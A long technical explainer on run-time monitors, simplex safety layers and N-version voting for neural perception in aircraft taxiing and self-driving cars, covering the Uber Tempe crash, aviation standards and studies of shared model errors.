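The engineers generated the selector and the contingency manager from formal specifications, with a proof that the software meets them. They also used a tool to check the contracts between components. Each contract states what a component guarantees about its output if its inputs meet certain assumptions. These proofs cover only the logic, so a selector that works exactly as specified can still choose a bad position if the GPS error is larger than the system assumes.

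### Tests with deliberately bad networks

To test the architecture, the engineers deliberately trained networks poorly. They trained one only on morning images and ran it at 4 p.m., and trained another only on afternoon images and ran it at noon, so the light and shadows on the pavement would have differed from those in training. The monitors intervened in both runs and kept the aircraft safe. In the noon run, they commanded it to slow or halt based on the predicted cross-track error.

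Cofer presents individual runs without totals, so nobody can calculate safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) or availability cost (AC) from them. The runs are good evidence that the mechanism works when the network has a gross defect and the monitors are healthy. They don't show how well the monitors would handle the rarer and subtler errors of a well-trained network, or how often they would stop it needlessly.

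Also, the defect in these runs was in the network, so the monitors did not share it. Glare or snow could hide the painted line from both the network and the computer-vision monitor, but GPS and inertial measurements do not depend on seeing the line.

### Why stopping works on the ground but not in the air

A taxiing aircraft can brake to a stop, and the crew can then take over or call for help. An aeroplane in flight has to keep moving because its wings need airflow to hold it up, so its fallback must be able to keep it flying. This usually requires data on where the ground and other aircraft are.

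An aircraft stopped on an active runway blocks the next one to land or take off, so Cofer lists minimizing unnecessary stops on the runway as a goal alongside keeping the aircraft on the pavement. Stopping also becomes a poor fallback late in the take-off run, when too little runway remains.

The project's next problem was keeping clear of other aircraft in flight. A network proposed manoeuvres, and the fallback was a conventional program called the baseline avoidance function. Collins Aerospace (2023) tested this arrangement with an intentionally defective network, and with a moving area of bad weather to avoid. The taxiing system's fallback needed only working brakes, but in flight the engineers had to provide a second way of avoiding traffic that is reliable in the situations where the network fails.

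### Later work on taxiing

Other researchers tried to reduce the number of errors that reach the monitors. In *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020) used the VerifAI toolkit to analyse and redesign Boeing's system. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, combined statistical analysis with run-time monitoring for a drone that follows a runway centreline by camera.

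*Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives the monitor's rule by working out which conditions on the network's outputs would keep the whole taxiing system safe. One condition might be that the estimate never jumps from far left to far right between consecutive images. In the case study, the conditions were small and understandable enough for engineers to use as run-time monitors. The researchers also measured how often the network produced each output and used this to estimate how often it would violate the conditions. Developers can therefore estimate in advance the rejection rate, which is the sum of SG and AC. To separate the two, they would still need to know how many of the rejected outputs were wrong.

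Boeing has since run demonstrations with a real aircraft. In 2025, a single-engine Cessna taxied back and forth on a runway at a NASA facility in California with its pilots largely hands-off, according to Boeing (2025). Engineers sent it digital commands from a nearby trailer. Warwick reports in *Boeing Assesses AI Certifiability In Automated Taxiing, Runway Safety* that Boeing was working with the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to determine what regulators should require of such systems.

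In an automated taxiing example from EASA's machine-learning guidance, the pilots have much of the responsibility for fault tolerance. They decide whether conditions are suitable, approve the route, watch the system, and intervene or switch it off if necessary. One expected benefit is that a crew member can monitor the system instead of steering, but that person may become complacent, as with Tesla's drivers. In a paper for Asia-Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) warns that "simply placing a human 'in the loop' is not enough".

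### What aviation bodies ask of a monitor

The taxiing demonstration followed ASTM International's F3269 standard, which sets out the run-time assurance pattern for any complex function, such as a neural network. The first edition, from 2017, covered drones, and a 2021 revision extended the approach to aircraft systems in general. Cofer explains that the aim was to persuade the US Federal Aviation Administration to accept the monitors and architecture as sufficient. Developers could then change the complex function without recertifying the whole vehicle, which would be valuable for a network they expect to retrain.

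In Issue 02 of its concept paper on machine learning (March 2024), EASA asks developers to first assess how well they have met its objectives for training and testing the model and for explaining its outputs. If too much risk remains, they should add protection in proportion to it, for example by monitoring the model's output, disabling the AI system when necessary, and recovering through a traditional backup. EASA may also require this protection to be independent of the model. It expects the need to grow with the system's autonomy and with how critical its function is.

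Under EASA's guidance, a monitor can make up for incomplete evidence about the network, but not for gaps in the safety assessment. The developer of a taxiing system would still have to analyse what happens if, for example, the aircraft stops on an active runway. EASA also wants the system to check whether operating conditions stay within acceptable limits and whether confidence in the output is as high as expected.

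None of this was binding in late 2026. EASA published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025, and comments closed in March 2026. According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, the agency had not yet published its responses by September, and a second proposal was due to adapt the general requirements to specific areas of aviation. EASA (2026) released a proposed Issue 03 of the concept paper in June, for comment until 12 August. It extends the guidance to advanced automation, where the human may be remote or absent. A monitor in such a system could not rely on alerting a pilot on board.

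The joint standard from SAE International and EUROCAE, two industry standards bodies, is also unfinished. It covers the development and assurance of aircraft systems that use machine learning, and is called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 at SAE. EUROCAE opened a draft for comment in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) then aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE still lists it as a draft, now with a target date of 31 December 2026.

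### Turning a safety rule into a monitor

Whatever the standards require, engineers have to specify what the monitor should check. For taxiing, the rule can be as simple as keeping the cross-track error below a limit, but a pedestrian detector requires them to define acceptable perception over time.

Yang and Wang (2025), in *Taming Silent Failures*, present a framework called FAME that builds monitors from such rules. Engineers write each rule in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how measured quantities may change over time. One of their examples is:

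G((dist < 30 ∧ is_ped) ⇒ F[0,0.1](conf > 0.8))

G means "always", and F[0,0.1] means "at some point within the next 0.1 seconds". The rule requires the detector's confidence to exceed 0.8 within 0.1 seconds whenever an object classified as a pedestrian is less than 30 metres away.

Engineers derive the rules from a hazard analysis, then test them in simulation against sensor dropouts, fog, glare and hidden objects. If a rule raises false alarms or misses a hazard, they adjust it. Software then converts each finished rule into a small program that reads the detector's inputs and outputs but not its internal layers. The program reports whether the rule holds and by what margin. If a rule requires a confidence of at least 0.8, a confidence of 0.95 gives a margin of 0.15, and 0.6 gives −0.2.

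The experiment required the detector to report any pedestrian within a 30-metre cone ahead of the car with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames. A monitor can check such a rule by storing the latest results in a fixed-size buffer. If the buffer holds 40 frames, at least 36 must pass. Yang and Wang's monitor used less than 0.1% of the detector's computing time and under 1 MB of memory.

The monitor was tested with a YOLOv4 detector in the CARLA simulator. In 100 ordinary driving scenarios, it raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult scenarios with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the detector broke the rule in 31, and the monitor caught 29 of these (93.5%). Per difficult scenario, SG was 0.29 and RH was 0.02.

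These numbers look far better than those of the runway experiment's monitors, but they measure something easier. Yang and Wang counted a failure whenever the detector's output broke the rule the monitor was checking, so the result mostly shows that the generated program implements its rule correctly. It doesn't show that the rule covers 93.5% of dangerous errors, and the experiment counted alarms rather than avoided collisions. Zero false alarms in 100 runs is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 3% per run, which could mean frequent needless braking over a day of driving.

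In one of the detected failures, a mailbox partly hid a pedestrian, and the detector's confidence fell from 0.95 to 0.6 for three frames before recovering. The detector never lost the pedestrian, so braking might have achieved nothing. Whether the monitor raises an alarm in such a case depends on how the rule is worded, because three low frames break a 90% rule only if the period is shorter than 30 frames. With a 20-frame buffer, 17 frames (85%) would pass and the monitor would raise an alarm, but with a 40-frame buffer, 37 frames (92.5%) would pass and it would not.

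In both missed cases, the detector classified the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, with high confidence. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose another rule, that the detector must never label a true pedestrian as a statue. This rule is useful in a simulator, where the pedestrians' locations are known, but on the road the monitor can't check it unless another sensor supplies that information. The same problem arises when the detector never recognizes a person, because a rule about objects classified as pedestrians does not apply to that person.

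### When the rule depends on another network

Some properties are hard to express with quantities such as distance and confidence. To check that a robot is not holding an object, for example, engineers would normally need to train another classifier, which could make its own mistakes. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, from May 2026, proposes using reference images instead.

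An encoder, a network trained beforehand on many images, converts each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes should get similar embeddings. An engineer supplies reference images of the condition of interest, and the monitor treats the condition as true when

min‖*z*ₜ − *z*_g‖ ≤ *ε*

Here *z*ₜ is the embedding of the current image, *z*_g is the embedding of each reference image in turn, and *ε* is a threshold. Engineers can combine such conditions with operators like "always" and "until", as in other temporal logics.

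In the paper's example, the rule is that the object must never be grasped, and the distance threshold is 0.409. The distances to the nearest reference image in four successive frames are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427. The first three frames satisfy the rule, the third by only 0.006, and the fourth violates it because the gripper has closed on the object. The thresholds come from example data through conformal prediction, the method that enlarged the runway boxes. The paper reports strong agreement with the true state across several robot manipulation tasks.

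This makes it possible to monitor conditions that engineers can show in examples but not easily define. For taxiing, they might supply photographs from the edge of the pavement and require that the embedding of the camera view never comes close to theirs. However, an engineer can no longer verify the rule by reading it. The temporal part is still precise, but whether a distance of 0.409 separates "grasped" from "ungrasped" depends on the encoder. The paper acknowledges that closeness between embeddings may not match the distinctions a monitor needs. A wet taxiway could be far from every reference image for reasons unrelated to the aircraft's position, and retraining the encoder could change all the distances.

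Run-time assurance relies on the monitor being easier to verify than the component it checks, but here the monitor contains its own neural network. If fog or unfamiliar lighting misleads both networks, the formal logic offers no protection. FAME avoids the extra encoder but still takes the label "pedestrian" from the detector it is checking. The taxiing system's position rule is more reliable because GPS and inertial sensors supply its measurements. Rules over embeddings therefore seem better suited to extra warnings than to use as the last safeguard.

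### Monitoring the present, near past and near future

*Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) proposes combining monitors that work on three time scales. A present-time monitor checks whether the latest value is within bounds. A near-past monitor looks for patterns over recent values, such as an estimate that has started to oscillate. A near-future monitor extrapolates the trend and raises an alarm if the value is about to leave the bounds. Kaakai works at Thales, a French aerospace and defence company, and co-chairs EUROCAE's group for ED-324.

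Their main concern is persistent errors. A well-designed system should tolerate a single wrong output, but the longer a model stays wrong, the more likely something else is to fail at the same time. Long runs of errors are most likely in conditions that last, such as glare or fog.

Cofer's contingency manager already checks the near future by predicting where the aircraft would stop, and FAME's 90% rule checks the near past. A near-past check can filter out a harmless flicker but needs several frames to confirm a problem. Checking the near future gives earlier warning, but a trend that reverses causes a false alarm. If any one monitor can stop the aircraft, the false alarms from all of them also add up.

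Kaakai and Raffi reported results only for the present-time part. They applied it to a Renault system that classifies photographs of welds, with rules for brightness and blur. An independent French laboratory, LNE, evaluated it on 11,000 images. The monitor caught 90% to 100% of images with medium or strong disturbance, depending on the type. Between 21% and 32% of its alarms were for images with little or no disturbance.

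The test counted disturbed images whether or not the classifier misclassified the weld, so it does not show what share of the model's errors were caught. A false alarm in a factory may only require an inspector to look again, but on a taxiway the same proportion of false alarms could cause repeated unnecessary stops. Kaakai and Raffi also set out a principle that applies at every time scale: the monitor should not share a dangerous failure mode with the model it monitors. Checking more frames from the same camera does not satisfy that principle if the camera cannot see the line.

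## A verifiable LiDAR check beside a neural obstacle detector

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo XC90, was driving itself with a human operator behind the wheel. Its software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the software tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly.

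### How the software lost the pedestrian's path

Uber's software used an object's type and previous positions to predict where it would go. For example, it predicted that a vehicle would continue along its lane, and it treated an object of unknown type as stationary. Whenever the software changed an object's type, it discarded the previous positions and treated the object as new.

| Seconds before impact | Type | Predicted path |
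|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

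The woman was walking across the road the whole time, and a record of her positions would have shown this however the software classified her. The car's LiDAR, eight radars and eleven cameras did not help, because the software merged their data into a single classification and a single track. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to watch for them.

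### A one-second pause to avoid false alarms

The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but did not brake hard. Uber had programmed a one-second pause before any emergency braking, during which the software could recheck the hazard or the operator could take over. Uber told investigators it was concerned that false alarms could cause extreme manoeuvres. After the pause, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, even though harder braking would have softened the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit the woman at 63 km/h (39 mph).

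Uber had thus accepted more residual hazard in return for higher availability, and relied on the operator to handle the added hazard. But the car did not alert the operator when the pause began, and she spent five of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause of the crash and Uber's inadequate management of safety risks as a contributing factor. It estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond.

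Removing the pause alone would not have prevented this collision. When the software recognized the emergency, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 19 m/s. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³, so the car needed up to 1.4 seconds to reach its maximum braking of 7 m/s². By a rough calculation, a car that braked at once would still have hit her at about 50 km/h, or about 35 km/h with the 20 m/s³ cap that Uber later adopted.

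Predicting her path earlier would have helped much more. Uber revised the software to keep an object's previous positions when its type changed, and to expect pedestrians to cross anywhere. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new version began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact and avoided the collision. Uber also removed the pause and reported no increase in false alarms. By then, however, it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

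The car also had Volvo's own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. This was because the Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and were likely to misinterpret each other's signals, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between commands from two systems. False alarms were not the reason. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that its sensors worked perfectly. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three.

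Volvo's system would have been an independent check, with its own radar, camera and software. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its radars and worked with Volvo on a priority rule so that both systems could run together. Restoring this check therefore took engineering work but did not require Uber to accept more false alarms.

### Detecting that something is there

In Tempe, the car's response depended on how the software classified the object. In *Perception Simplex*, Bansal, Kim and colleagues (2022) propose a check that only needs to detect whether something is in the way. They cite the Tempe crash and three other fatal crashes. In those three, a driver-assistance system failed to detect a truck, a semi-trailer or a roadside crash barrier. Their design applies the simplex architecture to obstacle detection. The taxiing aircraft used the same architecture to limit its steering.

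The design has two layers. The mission layer drives the car using ordinary self-driving software, including neural networks. The safety layer detects obstacles using Depth Clustering, a geometric LiDAR algorithm that uses no neural network. The safety layer brakes if it detects a dangerous obstacle that the mission layer has missed.

The safety layer can do without classification. A car avoids a collision if its position is never inside any individual obstacle, which is the same as never being inside the combined area that all the obstacles occupy. To stay out of that area, the car doesn't need to know where one obstacle ends and the next begins, or what any of them is.

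Bansal and colleagues reduce the other requirements in the same way. An obstacle's height matters only if the car might fit underneath. An object completely hidden behind a nearer one can be ignored, since the car would hit the nearer one first. Overestimating a distance can cause a collision, so that error needs a strict limit. Underestimating it makes the car brake early, which is a nuisance but not dangerous. The remaining requirements concern only the distance to the obstacle and a line on the road that the car must not cross.

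Classification still helps the mission layer predict how an object will move and choose between braking and swerving. If a deer jumps into the road, for example, hitting it may be safer than swerving into another vehicle, and the safety layer cannot make that judgement.

### When the algorithm is certain to detect an obstacle

The safety layer is useful as a safeguard only if engineers know what it can detect. The same team addressed this in *Verifiable Obstacle Detection* (2022) by deriving a detectability model, which gives the conditions in which the algorithm always detects an obstacle. In its simplest form, the condition is:

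*y* ≥ *ax* + *b*

Here *y* is the obstacle's height, *x* is its distance, and *a* and *b* depend on the LiDAR and the algorithm's settings. To establish such a rule, engineers have to define what counts as detection, list the constraints under which the rule applies, and prove that the algorithm follows it.

A rotating LiDAR sends out beams at fixed angles, one above another. For each pair of neighbouring beams, the algorithm calculates the slope of the line between the two points they hit. On a flat road the slope is about 0°, and on the back of a truck it is about 90°. If the slope changes by more than a threshold (10° in the tests), the algorithm marks the point as part of an obstacle.

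If two beams hit a vertical surface, the algorithm will always detect it. The slope rises from 0° on the road to 90° on the surface in at most two steps, so at least one step is 45° or more, well above the threshold.

If only one beam hits the obstacle, the algorithm may miss it. Suppose a LiDAR is mounted 2.2 metres above the road and has beams pointing 3°, 2° and 1° downward. The 3° beam hits the road 42 metres away. At 50 metres, the 2° beam is 0.45 metres above the road and the 1° beam is 1.33 metres above. Both beams would hit a box 1.4 metres tall at that distance, and the algorithm would be certain to detect it. Only the 2° beam would hit a box 0.6 metres tall. The line from the last point on the road to that point on the box rises 0.45 metres over 8 metres, a slope of about 3°, so the algorithm would treat the box as road.

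Real LiDARs have more closely spaced beams. For the 64-beam LiDAR in the Waymo Open Dataset, a public collection of driving data, Bansal and colleagues calculated a minimum detectable height of less than half a metre at every distance up to 75 metres. They extended the proof to sloping surfaces, obstacles with a gap underneath (such as cars), uneven ground and small measurement errors.

The model has three constraints. Every beam that hits something solid must return a signal strong enough to record. The obstacle must be wide enough for a beam to hit it, about 17 centimetres at 75 metres. And at least one beam must hit the road in front of the obstacle, which excludes anything within 6.7 metres of Waymo's main LiDAR, although additional low-mounted LiDARs could cover that area.

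### From a missed obstacle to the brakes

While the car is moving, the safety layer compares its own list of obstacles with the mission layer's. If both layers have detected an obstacle, the safety layer lets the mission layer handle it. If the mission layer has missed one, the safety layer calculates whether the car and the obstacle could collide before the car can stop, allowing for the obstacle's greatest possible acceleration. If they could, it applies the brakes.

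This logic might not have helped in the Tempe crash. According to the NTSB, the software tracked the pedestrian continuously but predicted her path incorrectly, whereas Bansal and colleagues say that changes of classification led the software to ignore her existence. If her position was on the mission layer's list, even as a bicycle or an unknown object, the safety layer would have counted her as detected and would not have braked. A check that also compared the planned path with her actual movement might have caught the error, but Perception Simplex does not include one.

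The safety layer also limits the car's speed, because early detection is useless if the car is going too fast to stop. Let *D* be the distance at which the safety layer reliably detects obstacles, minus any safety margin, *L* the delay before braking, and *a* the deceleration. The highest safe speed *v* is the one at which the stopping distance, calculated as in the Tesla example, equals *D*:

*v* = √((*aL*)² + 2*aD*) − *aL*

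With reliable detection up to 50 metres, a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s², *aL* is 3.5 m/s and the limit is √(12.25 + 700) − 3.5 ≈ 23 m/s, or about 83 km/h. If detection is reliable only up to 25 metres, the limit falls to 15.5 m/s (56 km/h).

In their simulation, Bansal and colleagues calculated a speed limit of 17.7 m/s (64 km/h) for an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the height of the back of a saloon car. This limit implies that the safety layer could guarantee detection only from about 21 metres, even though the LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. The LiDAR had 32 beams, half as many as Waymo's, so the gaps between beams were probably the main restriction. A LiDAR with more beams would raise the speed limit.

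The speed limit also depends on the delay, for which the calculation allowed only 0.01 seconds. The safety layer's two components could take up to about 0.05 seconds in the worst case, not counting any wait for the next scan. With a delay of 0.5 seconds, the limit would be 14.4 m/s (52 km/h).

### Tests on recorded and simulated obstacles

Bansal and colleagues first tested the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes chosen at random from the Waymo dataset. The scenes contained 98,224 labelled obstacles, counting each object once for every frame it appeared in. The researchers excluded obstacles that were too close for the main LiDAR or posed no risk of collision, which left 7,565.

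An automatic comparison found that the algorithm had detected 7,402 of these (97.8%). To count, a detection had to cover at least 75% of the obstacle's width as seen from the car, and could overestimate the distance by no more than 10 centimetres plus 5%. The researchers examined the other 163 by hand. They attributed 153 to labels that were misplaced or larger than the real object, and 10 to a single vehicle that the algorithm had split into two boxes. They concluded that the algorithm had missed no obstacles.

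This is good evidence that the algorithm works in clear weather, but the final result of zero depends on the researchers' judgement of their own algorithm. The 7,565 obstacles are also not independent cases, because many are the same object in successive frames. The researchers counted only misses, so the test does not show how often the safety layer would detect something that wasn't there, or how much these false detections would reduce the system's availability.

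The second test used a driving simulator, with Baidu's Apollo 5.0 as the mission layer. The car approached a stationary vehicle at eight initial speeds from 5 to 40 m/s and ten initial distances from 10 to 100 metres. The researchers ran each combination ten times in each of three configurations, for 2,400 runs in total. In the first, the mission layer drove alone. In the second, the car braked from the start, which gave the best result braking could achieve. In the third, the researchers deleted the stationary vehicle from the mission layer's detections, so only the safety layer could prevent a crash.

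At initial speeds below the 17.7 m/s limit, the safety layer prevented collisions as well as braking from the start did. It could not prevent every collision, since a car that starts at 15 m/s only 10 metres from an obstacle cannot stop in time. Above the limit, the safety layer allowed more collisions than braking from the start. Some of these faster runs still ended safely, partly because false detections had made the car brake early.

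These results match the theory, but only three of the eight speeds (5, 10 and 15 m/s) were below the limit. The test also covered only one type of fault and one type of obstacle, so it mainly confirms that the software does what the proof requires.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee covers stationary obstacles and those moving away from the car. It does not cover an oncoming car or a pedestrian walking into the road, although braking would usually reduce the speed of impact. It also does not cover obstacles below the chosen minimum height, such as low debris or a person lying on the road, if the beams pass over them or only one beam hits them. Bansal and colleagues assume that regulators will set the size below which a car may fail to detect an obstacle.

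The proof also covers only the step that separates obstacles from the road. The full algorithm then groups points into objects and filters out noise to reduce false alarms, and a mistake in either step could remove a real obstacle. The full algorithm was tested on recorded scenes, but those tests do not prove that the later steps are correct.

Weather is a more serious limitation, because fog, smoke, rain and dust weaken the beams or reflect them too early. Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze reduces a LiDAR's range by a factor of ten and dense fog by a factor of a hundred. Haze would therefore cut a range of 75 metres to 7.5 metres, and the speed limit would fall to 7.3 m/s (26 km/h), assuming a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 7 m/s². In dense fog the range would be 0.75 metres, which is less than the distance to the nearest point where a beam hits the road, so the model would no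 longer apply.

The car can lower its speed limit only if it detects that the LiDAR's range has decreased. The design leaves this to other methods, which must detect degraded visibility as Tesla's system was meant to do for cameras. The guarantee also excludes very dark, transparent or reflective surfaces, which can prevent a beam from returning, and attacks that send false signals to the LiDAR.

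Even with a different algorithm, the check is also not fully independent if it uses the same LiDAR as the neural network. A loose or dirty sensor could hide an obstacle from both at once, which is a common-cause failure. If the network used only cameras, the LiDAR would provide a check from a separate sensor, as radar could for Tesla's cameras. But the network would probably be less accurate without LiDAR data, so designers may have to choose between better perception and a more independent check.

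### Letting the safety layer use the neural network

Perception Simplex can also brake unnecessarily. The safety layer has no lane information, so it may treat a car parked beside the road as a hazard. Its only response to a hazard is to stop, even if the vehicle could steer around it.

In *Synergistic Simplex*, Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026) propose letting the two layers exchange information. The neural network could send lane positions to the safety layer, and the safety layer could alert the mission layer to obstacles the mission layer has missed. They note that ISO 26262, the main functional-safety standard for cars, and DO-178C, its counterpart for aircraft software, do not allow a safety layer to rely on information from a component that engineers cannot verify. Otherwise, an error in that component could spread to the safeguard meant to catch it.

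It is easier to show that the safety layer can safely send information to the mission layer. When the mission layer proposes an unsafe action, the safety layer sends it the obstacle's location and requests another plan. It checks the new plan and brakes if that is also unsafe. So every action the car takes either has passed the check or comes from the safety layer. The proof assumes that the check never passes an unsafe action and that the car always starts from a state in which it can still brake safely.

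The proof uses a diagram of which functions depend on which to limit what information the safety layer may take from the neural network. The safety layer may use the output of a neural network function only if neither that function nor the obstacle detector depends on the other. Lane detection meets this condition. An image-processing step that feeds the obstacle detector does not, because one error there could cause errors in both the detector and the safety layer. The proof also excludes functions that use the detector's output, because feeding their results back to the safety layer would create a loop that the proof does not cover.

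If only the obstacle detector fails, the safety layer still works, so the original guarantee holds. If lane detection fails as well, the outcome depends on how errors spread. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error causes an unsafe plan directly, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. When both functions have failed, the probability of an unsafe plan is:

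- without a safety layer: *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂
- with Perception Simplex: *f*₁
- with Synergistic Simplex: *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃

For example, if *f*₁ and *f*₃ are 0.5 and *f*₂ is 0.8, the probabilities are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.7. Sharing lane information therefore halves the protection here. Bansal and colleagues point out that neither design guarantees safety when both functions fail, and that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, just as one with faulty brakes is.

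That defence is reasonable if such double failures are rare, but the definition of independence does not ensure that they are, because two functions can meet it while depending on the same camera. In the test, a single neural network, TransFuser++, produced both the lane estimates and the obstacle detections from the same camera and LiDAR data. Glare could make it both miss a stopped car and misplace the lane boundary, so that the safety layer assigned the car to the next lane. Perception Simplex would brake for that car, while Synergistic Simplex might only ease off the accelerator. To show that the exchange is safe in practice, developers would need to measure how often the two functions fail together.

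### What the exchange gained

In the new design, the safety layer brakes for obstacles in the car's own lane, releases the accelerator for those in adjacent lanes, and ignores those further away. Bansal and colleagues tested this in the CARLA simulator in daylight and clear weather, with no other traffic. They recorded the network driving an empty road, then replayed its commands with an obstacle present, as if the network had missed it. Each system drove each scene ten times.

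| System | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane | Average time for completed routes, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 10.5 s |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 15.3 s |
| Synergistic Simplex, with lane information | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 15.1 s |

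Both safety layers prevented every collision when the obstacle was in the car's lane. When it was in the next lane, there was no collision to prevent, so any intervention was unnecessary. Lane information reduced the availability cost in that scene from 0.9 to 0.3, measured over whole routes. The obstacle was deliberately placed close to the car's lane, so these figures don't show how often either system would stop needlessly in ordinary traffic. Each run also ended as soon as the car stopped completely, although a real car might be able to continue.

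The researchers had to test feedback to the mission layer separately because TransFuser++ cannot accept it. In another simulator, nuPlan, a planner that could use the obstacle's location completed 29 of 39 routes (74%) with a missed obstacle in its lane. It succeeded when it began changing lanes before the car reached the zone in which the safety layer would brake. No test has yet combined both directions of communication in one driving system.

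## Several models voting on the same scene

N-version perception runs several neural networks on the same task and compares their outputs, while Perception Simplex checks a neural network with a simpler LiDAR algorithm. If two of three networks classify a road sign as "stop" and the third classifies it as "30", the system acts on "stop". The vote corrects the third network's error, whereas a monitor could only have rejected that network's output.

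The idea comes from N-version programming, which dates from 1978. Separate programmers write programs from the same specification, the programs run in parallel, and a voter picks the majority output. Fumio Machida's group at the University of Tsukuba in Japan has applied the idea to machine learning, partly with researchers at the University of Luxembourg.

In a keynote on this work, Machida (2025) described three arrangements for two versions. Two models can process the same image, one model can process two images of the same scene, or two models can each process a separate image. The second image can come from another camera or from software that rotates the original or adds noise to it.

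### What a vote achieves if models err independently

Suppose a task has only two possible answers, such as "pedestrian" and "no pedestrian". Three models are each wrong on 5% of inputs, and their errors are independent. A majority vote is wrong when at least two of them are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.007

That is about 0.7% of inputs. A stricter system accepts only unanimous answers, so it errs only when all three models are wrong, which happens on 0.05³, or about 0.01%, of inputs. But the models disagree on about 14% of inputs, and the system gives no answer on those.

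Now suppose that all three models err on the same 2% of inputs, perhaps because fog hides the pedestrian. Each model still errs on 5% of inputs overall, and the models' other errors are independent of one another.

| Rule | Wrong, independent errors | No answer, independent errors | Wrong, 2% shared errors | No answer, 2% shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 5% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Majority of three | 0.7% | 0% | 2.3% | 0% |
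| Unanimous three | 0.01% | 14% | 2.0% | 9% |

If all the models make the same errors on 2% of inputs, neither rule can reduce the error rate below 2%, even with a hundred models. Shared errors also reduce the benefit of requiring unanimity. When errors are independent, a majority vote gives 58 times as many wrong answers as unanimity. With the shared errors, unanimity lowers the error rate only from 2.3% to 2.0%, and the system gives no answer on 9% of inputs.

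### Separately written programs that failed together

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at two American universities, each working alone, wrote 27 programs that decided from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs and compared the results with those of a well-tested reference program.

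Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of inputs. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 127 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, and on two of them eight programs failed at once.

Some students made the same mistake. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which can give a different result at limited numerical precision. Others checked only one of the two angles at which three points lie on a straight line. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people make mistakes in the same places.

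Their count somewhat overstates the risk that a vote would fail, because each program produced 241 results per input and a single wrong one counted as a failure. Two programs could therefore fail on the same input with different outputs, which a voter would detect. Knight and Leveson stressed that they had tested only one problem and that N-version programming might still help, though less than if the programs failed independently. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

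Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that, for the most critical systems, testing cannot establish whether programs fail independently. If two programs each fail about once in 100,000 hours, and do so independently, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. That is more than a million years, which is too long to test.

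People have recently started experimenting with N-version programming again because language models have made extra versions of a program cheap to produce, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026).

### How often vision models share errors

Three experiments on traffic signs allow the same comparison for neural networks. Slides from the University of Tsukuba (2019) give the errors of three networks on 2,520 images. Wen, Mendonça and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-version Machine Learning and Rejuvenation for Resilient Perception in Safety-critical Systems*, trained the image classifiers AlexNet, ResNet50 and LeNet on German road signs. Gao, Wen and Machida (2025), in *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting*, evaluated AlexNet, VGG16 and EfficientNetB0 on 6,315 images. The last column is calculated from each model's own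 error rate.

| Experiment | What it counts | Observed | Expected if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight and Leveson | Inputs on which two or more programs failed | 1,255 | About 127 |
| University of Tsukuba | Images that all three networks got wrong | 64 | About 1 |
| Wen and colleagues | Share of one model's errors that another model also made | 37% | About 5% |
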